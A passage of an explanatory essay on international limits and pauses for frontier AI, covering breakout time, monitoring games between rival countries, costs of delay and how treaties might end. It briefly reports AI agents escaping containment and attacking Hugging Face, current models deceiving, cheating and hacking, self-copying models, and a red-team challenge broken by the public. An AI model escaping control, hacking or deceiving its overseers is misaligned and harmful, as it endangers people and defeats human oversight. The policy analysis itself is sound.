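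However, a developer usually needs many more chips to test an idea at scale and build a better model with it. A training run on monitored chips could reveal the new method. Inspectors would compare the run's code with the methods known when the ban began, preferably using software that kept the rest of the code private. This approach is promising because it controls the use of an idea, so inspectors don't need to know what every researcher is thinking.

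Checking compliance fails if the violator has a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Today such a project would also need rare experts. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough for governments to keep track of. Once AI models can do the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. A ban might still deter most of the work. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

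### Bans on efficiency research

Research that reduces the computation needed to train AI is the hardest kind to ban, but there is a serious argument for trying. At Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, governments would have to lower a training limit of 10^24 operations to 10^22 within two years. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, can perform 10^22 operations in about 15 days. Governments that let efficiency research continue would therefore soon have to monitor clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

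Efficiency research that makes existing AI cheaper can't be clearly separated from research that makes frontier AI more powerful. A method that halves the memory a model needs might let a hospital run it on its own computers and reduce electricity use, but it might also help a frontier company train a more powerful model. University groups with few chips have a particular reason to study such methods, and a strict ban might force them to stop work that mainly made existing AI cheaper.

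Enforcement would also change how computer scientists work. Scher discusses requiring researchers in high-risk areas to register their plans and submit their results before publication. Stricter options include monitoring software on their work devices and secure rooms where phones aren't allowed. American law already treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, but few civilians need that knowledge. Computer scientists, by contrast, often share code publicly, and people far outside the frontier companies use it.

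Screening would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 AI projects break the rules, and inspectors screen them all with software that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of lawful projects. The software would flag 90 violations and 1,998 lawful projects, so about 96% of the flagged projects would be lawful. Each flagged project would have to wait for a review, and cautious scientists might avoid the field.

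The more AI research governments keep secret, the less inspectors can learn from published papers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read published science for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. A government could also use the monitoring to spy on opponents or suppress research it dislikes. Scher acknowledges these risks and notes that even well-meaning officials could damage lawful research by implementing the rules badly.

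A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Governments could restrict efficiency research at the few companies that train frontier models and ban new methods from large monitored training runs, while leaving university research unrestricted. This would avoid most of the harm to science and let inspectors concentrate on places they can visit. But researchers would keep publishing new methods, and anyone with enough undeclared chips could use them.

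## How much warning a breach would leave

Inspectors don't have to catch a violation on the day it begins, but they have to catch it early enough for other governments to stop the violator from getting a dangerous model. That is possible if:

breakout time > time to detect the breach + time to respond

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. Suppose it is ten months. If inspectors need eight months to notice the breach and governments need another four to act, the response comes two months too late, even though inspectors detected the breach.

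### The one-year margin in the Iran agreement

The idea of breakout time became well known through the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. The US government wanted its negotiators to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

For Iran, breakout meant producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb designers prefer about 93%. Centrifuges raise the percentage in many small steps, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation is simple:

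breakout time = remaining work ÷ work the centrifuges do in a year

The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which could each do up to about 1 SWU a year. An efficient bomb needs about 25 kg of 93% uranium. The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gives the work needed for each kilogram, which leads to these times:

| Starting material | Work per kg of 93% uranium | Starting material for one bomb | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
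|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 202 SWU | 5,800 kg | 12 months |
| 5% uranium-235 | 58 SWU | 490 kg | 3.4 months |
| 60% uranium-235 | 5.3 SWU | 39 kg | 10 days |

The agreement limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kg of uranium enriched to less than 4%. That was too little for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start much of the work from natural uranium. To comply, Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad and removed two-thirds of its centrifuges. According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, this raised its breakout time from two or three months to at least 12 months. Negotiators could trade one limit against another, such as a larger stockpile for fewer centrifuges.

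The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that the one-year figure covered only the uranium, and that turning uranium into a weapon would take several more months. The figure also left out secret sites, where US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb than at the sites inspectors were watching. Working only at secret sites would take much longer, but inspectors might not notice that it had begun.

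The margin would also have shrunk over time, even if Iran had obeyed every rule. Barack Obama conceded in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015) that better centrifuges could cut breakout time almost to zero by years 13 to 15. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that breakout time would be about ten weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks from year 16.

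The agreement collapsed long before then. The United States left it in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by December 2020 the breakout time was three to four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has not let inspectors return to them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November in which the inspectors admitted they did not know where one enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Without that information, nobody outside Iran can calculate the breakout time with confidence.

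### An AI limit two to three years from danger

A September 2026 proposal would limit AI by breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team, starting from a permitted model, would need to build dangerous AI. Governments would permit only models for which that time is still two to three years. The proposal defines AI as dangerous once it can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out biological attacks.

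The author mainly wants to guarantee one year of warning, so that slow institutions have time to react. The three-year target allows for error, because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If the true breakout time is a third of the estimate, a limit set at three years still leaves one year of warning, while a limit set at one year leaves only four months.

As with Iran, governments could loosen one restriction in exchange for tightening another. For example, they might permit a more capable model if they also halved the number of chips that any one organisation could hold.

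The limit would have to change with circumstances. Suppose the best permitted model, Model 8, is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. A violator who started from Model 8 would now reach the dangerous level sooner, so the authority might order developers to delete Model 8 and go back to Model 7. If someone instead published an open-weight model above the limit, nobody could withdraw it. The authority would then have to reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

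Efficiency gains can greatly shorten the warning. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a pause is enforceable only while a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100 chips, or more still if the violator hides them. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take 6.4 years to perform 10^27 operations. If training became ten times as efficient, which is Epoch AI's best guess for one year, the same chips could get the same result in 7.7 months. After another tenfold gain, they would need only 23 days. Deleting Model 8 would do little to stop a violator who could train a new model from scratch that quickly, so inspectors would also have to find smaller groups of chips.

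The author thinks that at the current pace AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself, so a limit at today's frontier would already miss the proposal's target. In the most drastic part of the proposal, the author's "gut instinct" is that companies should delete some existing models, including at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

The author estimates that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the frontier. A violator could start from those, so deleting every stronger model would only lengthen a breakout time of 12–24 months to 18–32 months at today's pace. Governments would probably also have to restrict chips to reach the target with any confidence.

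Rivals also couldn't be sure that the models were gone. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that Iran shipped abroad, and Iran could not keep a copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more copies along the way. The weights of the best open models take about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

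A country could also leave an agreement openly, in which case the notice period would determine how much warning the others had. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares possible notice periods with the time needed to build a large data centre. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in around four months. Four months' notice would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. The 12 months in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues look safer, although a country could still start building before giving notice.

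### The last stretch

The September proposal contrasts AI with uranium. A capable model speeds up the research that produces its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not help enrich more uranium. Getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model might therefore be faster than getting from 60% to 80%.

The last stretch before a dangerous AI model may well be short, but so is the last stretch of enriching uranium for a bomb. By Holdren's figures, uranium enriched to 5% for a power station has already had 71% of the enrichment work that a bomb requires, and uranium enriched to 60% has had 97%. The more important difference is that physicists can calculate how much work remains, while nobody knows how far a given AI model is from a dangerous one.

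In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which AI progresses from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Between those two milestones, research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast. At full speed, the whole progression takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only about three.

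A secret project would normally have fewer chips than a leading company. In Gan's equations, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with a sixteenth of the leader's compute works at a quarter of the speed. The table applies those equations to a secret project that starts from the best permitted model and doubles its compute every six months, as the leader does.

| Best permitted model | With the leader's full compute | With a quarter of it | With a sixteenth of it |
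|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone | 18 months | 27 months | 37 months |
| Halfway to the second | 3 months | 5.5 months | 10 months |

On these assumptions, a three-year target would allow models at the first milestone only if no secret project could have more than about a fifteenth of the leader's compute. If the limit were halfway up the scale, a project of that size would need only ten months. The numbers depend on the assumed tenfold speedup, but any large speedup makes the upper part of the scale much quicker to cross than the lower part.

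### A pause between two rivals

Gan uses the model mainly to ask how long two rival countries would both prefer a pause to a race. The follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done.

If the leader stops alone, the follower gains on it quickly at first and then more slowly, because there is less and less left to copy. With constant research speed:

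catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio, at the moment the leader stops, of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9 and δ is 13.2%, the follower needs 12 months, twice its original lag. The 12 months is another figure from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of diffusion to match it, so it is an input to the model rather than a result.

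Suppose that both countries agree to pause. Neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every 12. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, its research is twice as fast as it would have been on the first day, and it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7. Gan calls this catch-up time the response window, because the leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

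Each government compares four outcomes, which Gan scores as follows:

| Outcome for one country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The scores combine the value of surviving (1), the value of controlling advanced AI (4), the chance of catastrophe and a penalty for each choice. If both countries pause, each has a 90% chance of surviving with half the control, and the penalty is 0.2, so the score is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance of survival is 60% and the penalty is 0.8, so the score is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get by pausing.

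Monitoring can change this because a cheater might get caught. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a chance of discovery p, cheating is no better than cooperating when:

(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5

This gives p = 32%. If monitoring exposes a cheater at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

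Each country pays 27 × m for monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Neither will pay more than it gains, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both countries will cooperate only if the monitoring they need is no more than the monitoring they are willing to pay for:

0.383 ÷ w ≤ 0.0556, so w ≥ 6.89 months

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Most that either will pay for | Can cooperation hold? |
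|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. Before then, cooperation is possible but not certain, because two countries that expect each other to race will race.

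### How far to trust the 18.9 months

The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the other national values, including the cost of monitoring, illustrative. Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
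| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

The example also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat for the leader. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits for the scheduled restart in month 36. The follower passes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If only the final milestone matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating.

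The dangers in the example are milder than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart and race. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold, but only until month 10.4.

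Deterring a government is also a weaker goal than stopping it. If there were just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either country would pay for. Anyone who thinks that one successful breach could end in extinction should want the stricter standard.

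The finding that the window shrinks is much better supported than the date. The window gets shorter in every variation Gan tried, as long as there is one at the start. It shrinks because compute grows, which is an assumption of the model, but governments could limit that growth. If both countries stopped adding chips, a secret project would no longer get a faster start each month, though customers would have to wait longer for more capacity. Without such a limit, a long pause would need cheaper monitoring or faster responses as time went on, and many supporters want a pause much longer than 18.9 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, and Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress.

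### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Governments that wait too long before agreeing on a limit may find that they can no longer enforce one. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| How easily governments could reverse it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI or much longer reasoning; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can run and copy itself without people |
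| Difficult | Chips that nobody is tracking; chip production that nobody is tracking; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; failure to deter violators |

These developments can make one another worse. Better algorithms, for example, make untracked chips more dangerous. If a consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

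Barnett considers it especially important not to train such a model. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but a small cluster can run it. Once the model existed, governments would have to monitor how people used chips as well as how they trained models. They would also need to watch for stolen copies, and someone might have taken one before the monitoring began.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help develop a harmful successor, even if they could not cause a catastrophe directly. Like the draft treaty, Barnett's plan lets people keep running today's models on the assumption that they don't meet this definition, but that assumption is no longer certain.

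Barnett is much surer about the direction of these trends than about their timing. Chips are spreading to more countries, researchers keep publishing better ways to train models across separate sites, and companies are trying to automate their own research. But nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first able to drive AI research by itself. Governments might not realise they had passed a point of no return until afterwards. The table therefore records one researcher's judgement, and parts of it are debatable. For example, a dangerous model that exists only on one company's servers is less hopeless than a published one, because a government could still take control of those servers.

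Barnett recommends that governments prepare before they have agreed on any limit. They could track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. These steps would not slow AI much, so a government that doubts the danger could take them without giving up much. They would also lengthen breakout time, because a violator would find it harder to collect enough chips in secret.

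### When a harmless model is too capable

A limit can be too high even if no model it permits could do serious damage by itself. Suppose a new model fails every test of hacking and weapons design but makes AI research three times as fast as it was with older models. A violator who would have needed 24 months to build something dangerous with the older models would need only eight with the new one. If governments take 12 months to detect a breach and respond, they could safely permit the older models but not the new one.

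A test for dangerous abilities would miss this difference, and a general benchmark might too. To set a limit by breakout time, governments would have to measure how much a model helps with AI research, then combine that with estimates of how many chips a violator could secretly use and how efficient the best available methods are. Whether a model is safe to permit might therefore depend on whether governments track nearly all of the world's chips.

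Governments can't calculate an AI breakout time the way physicists calculated Iran's nuclear breakout time. They could get partial evidence by giving a skilled team an older model and a fixed number of chips, then timing how long the team took to reproduce a later advance without knowing the method. This would be expensive, and the next advance might be harder or easier than the last. Without better evidence, a cautious limit would have to be set well below the first model that fails a danger test, and developers would have to give up some useful and harmless models to preserve the warning time.

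## What delay would gain, what it would cost and how it would end

Even a limit that rivals accept and inspectors can check is worth having only if the delay does more good than harm. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so in his view studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slower progress gave them another year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

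This argument is convincing for alignment experiments, but other preparations did not need capable models. Governments could have started tracking chips in 2023, or paid engineers to work out how inspectors might check a data centre. Three years later, barely 50 people were working on that problem. The argument could also justify waiting forever, since researchers in 2029 may consider today's models just as primitive. Amodei's case for acting now is stronger because the Hugging Face incident gave researchers a serious failure to explain and fix.

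### Whether researchers would use the time well

Most proposals would leave existing models running, so researchers could keep testing them and improve the tools for monitoring them. If companies had to delete GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, as the September proposal on breakout time suggests, researchers would lose some of their best models to study.

They also can't study models that nobody has built. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to be most productive just after a developer has built a system with the necessary capabilities but before deploying it widely. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, before the easier problems run out. A short pause then would reduce risk more than an equally long pause today. But the developer would have to contain the system while studying it, and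 OpenAI failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

AI models could do some of the safety research. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects this to help a lot. But a strict pause would limit researchers to the models they already had, and METR found current models weakest at the kind of open-ended judgement that alignment research needs.

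Companies might also use a delay for something other than safety research. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Anthropic could later reassign the staff it moved to safety projects. A rule that reserved part of each company's compute for published safety research would be more dependable.

A pause can increase the risk of catastrophe if it doesn't produce useful safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model in use, which continues every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which a pause only postpones. Suppose the models in use have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and moving on to stronger models has a 50% chance. A year's pause adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk before the stronger models arrive.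 Research during that year would only have to reduce the later risk from 50% to 48.8% to offset this. If the stronger models carried only a 2% risk, however, no amount of safety research could offset the risk added by the pause. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about how dangerous the next models will be.

### How much time would be enough

Gan also calculates how productive safety research would have to be, using an 18-month progression like the one in the example of two rival countries. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's monthly limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company used all its compute on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

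A rival would catch up after a delay of about 12 months, so the company has at most 30 months in all. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the job would take about 34 months, and no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan chose a value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the scenario shows only that a one-year delay could be enough.

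Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years, even with AI helping to do the safety research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He estimates from his modelling that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though that is probably a slight underestimate.

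Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. Slowing down helps a driver who can see further than the car's stopping distance. The equivalent for AI would be tests that reveal a danger early enough for the company to stop before building the dangerous model. Current tests don't reliably do this, which supports Häggström's view, but a slower pace would give testers more time between models.

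Other critics think the debate focuses too much on the speed of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers in one of their tests clearly rejected papers written by frontier agents.

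Resilience protects people against models that already exist and against countries that ignore a limit. But slow institutions offer little protection against a group of AI agents that breaks into computers within days. Patching software and preparing vaccines also take time, so people who put resilience first have some reason to want slower AI progress too, as long as governments use the delay for that work.

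### What people would give up

The greatest harm from delay could come from postponing medical advances. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay could result in tens of millions of additional deaths.

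That figure is an upper limit for most pauses, because companies could keep using existing models for medical research. New treatments also need years of clinical trials. If every trial started a year later, patients would still wait an extra year. But if a shortage of trial capacity were already holding treatments back, faster discovery would mostly increase the number waiting to be tested. Kapoor and colleagues would therefore look for ways to speed up drug testing, which could help patients with or without a pause.

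Gan estimates what customers would lose if a company did safety research first and developed its models later. On Gan's main assumptions, the least costly version spends 7.5 months on safety first and costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. A more cautious version, designed for less productive safety research, leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and costs 13% of that value. The loss is this small only because the later services are so much more valuable. Under this version, customers would get nothing for the first two years, and few companies could survive that long without customers.

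A delay uses up a country's lead, and it can also change who holds power. A limit on the speed of progress protects the leading companies, as critics of Amodei's plan complain, but a fixed ceiling on capability lets smaller companies catch up. A ban on releasing models could concentrate power most, because a company could keep using its best model while everyone else had older ones.

A pause could also give governments too much power. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, reducing openness and increasing the risk of a coup. A worldwide pause without exemptions would avoid some of these problems, but it would need a powerful enforcement system that governments could abuse.

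### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that safe superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when:

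(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

The choice changes when waiting makes AI safer. Let p be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Before superintelligence, a person's yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40, and afterwards it is m₁ = 1/1,400. The best waiting time is:

t = ln(p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)) ÷ r

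A negative result means launching immediately. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, but when progress is very slow, waiting often isn't worth the deaths in the meantime.

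Under the formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is down to 19%, whether the risk started at 20%, 50% or 80%. Someone who also valued future generations would almost certainly want to wait longer. Bostrom's own 2003 paper found that, from that point of view, very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

In more detailed versions of the model, the best choice is usually a short pause of months or a few years after the technology exists. If people can also choose how quickly to reach that stage, in many versions they do best to get there sooner than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent. That reading is partly fair, but Bostrom says the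 analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, and in the forum edition he advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

Forum readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* raised other objections. One argued that many people care about their children and humanity's survival, so even a calculation about existing people should include more than their own lifespans. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but defended the narrower view as one part of a more complex ethics. Another reader argued that AI might leave people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Several wanted more attention to extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such life extension would justify a longer delay. In the paper's example, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense if people were confident that age-related decline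 would slow by 90% within five years.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

An overhang is a stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up during a pause. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, so AI may advance faster than it would have without the pause. Society would also have missed the chance to adapt to intermediate models. Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, and prefers pacing because it would "flatten the curve".

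Gan's equations can show how large the effect of extra chips might be. In them, research is twice as fast after a 12-month pause, because companies keep adding chips. Suppose a pause begins at the start of Gan's 18-month development period and companies later resume with the same share of compute for research:

| Length of pause | Development time afterwards | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
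| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

In this example, the overhang cancels more than half of the 12-month delay and leaves people less time to react once development resumes. The final milestone still arrives later than it would have without a pause. The outcome could be better or worse, depending on what researchers learned during the pause.

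Governments could prevent this jump by limiting research compute after the pause. A company that waited a year would have four times as much compute, so it could follow its original 18-month path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. This would preserve the full 12-month delay, and the company could use the compute this frees for safety research or to serve customers. The jump would also be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the pause, either because the law limited purchases or because investors lost interest.

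Better algorithms are harder to hold back than chips. If training became three times as efficient during a one-year pause and compute quadrupled, the first new training run could have 12 times as much effective compute as runs before the pause. Ideas would accumulate more slowly if researchers could not test them at full scale, but a very long pause might last until people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that restricts only large training runs and ends all at once. It is much weaker against a rule that also slows growth in the supply of chips and lets companies resume gradually.

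### When the restrictions should end

An agreement's purpose affects whether and how it should end. If governments never want anyone to build superintelligence, the agreement doesn't need a way to end. If they only want time to prepare, they can set an end date. If they want to wait until AI is safe, someone has to recognise when it is.

Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a compute limit signed by NATO countries and China might end. A relaxation condition raises the limit, while a termination condition ends the agreement. None of the nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies a success that would end it. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke grades seven options, including on how accurately they reflect the danger and how easily members could verify them:

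| When the limit would loosen | Accuracy | Ease of checking | A likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Medium | High | The limit might remain after AI becomes safe |
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to speed up as soon as it expires |
| After extraordinary events that let a member leave | Low | Low | Other members may dispute the reason |
| If AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident to keep the limit |
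| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | The project might become very powerful |
| When society is prepared | High | Medium | Nobody agrees on how to measure this |
| When members meet conditions they write later | Not graded | Not graded | They may never agree on the conditions |

Preparedness is the most accurate because it covers both AI safety research and society's ability to cope. But a safety condition is at least as hard to define as a capability limit. For example, governments might raise the limit once a model above a certain capability resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. They would have to measure the model's capability and decide how many people should attack it, for how long and with what tools. In one case Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got it to fail on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge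 to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Passing that test would also give little evidence about whether the model might pursue its own aims. Governments could ask a council of experts to judge the overall risk, but the experts might weigh job losses, misuse and extinction differently from the governments that appointed them. Companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy whatever condition the council chose, even if their models were still dangerous. A limit on capability gives companies an incentive to make their models look weak instead, but in both cases regulators have to measure something that developers can manipulate.

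Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose exit conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The idea comes partly from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries agreed to study the problem before they agreed on specific limits. Finke reverses that order, so the restrictions would apply while members worked out when to lift them.

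This gives governments time to learn what a sensible condition would be, but it also gives power to any country that wants to resume development, because that country could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. If the agreement continued by default, a country that wanted a permanent ban would have the same power. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide if unanimity seems unlikely, but the United States and China would probably both insist on a veto.

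A sudden expiry could also cause an overhang. If available compute quadrupled every year, developers would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. Members could instead schedule small increases in the limit and agree in advance on the evidence that would postpone the next one. If a country then blocked every new agreement, the limit would loosen gradually rather than allow an immediate return to full speed. Members would still need to adjust the schedule regularly as algorithms improved, because an increase that looked small at signing might permit a much more capable model five years later.
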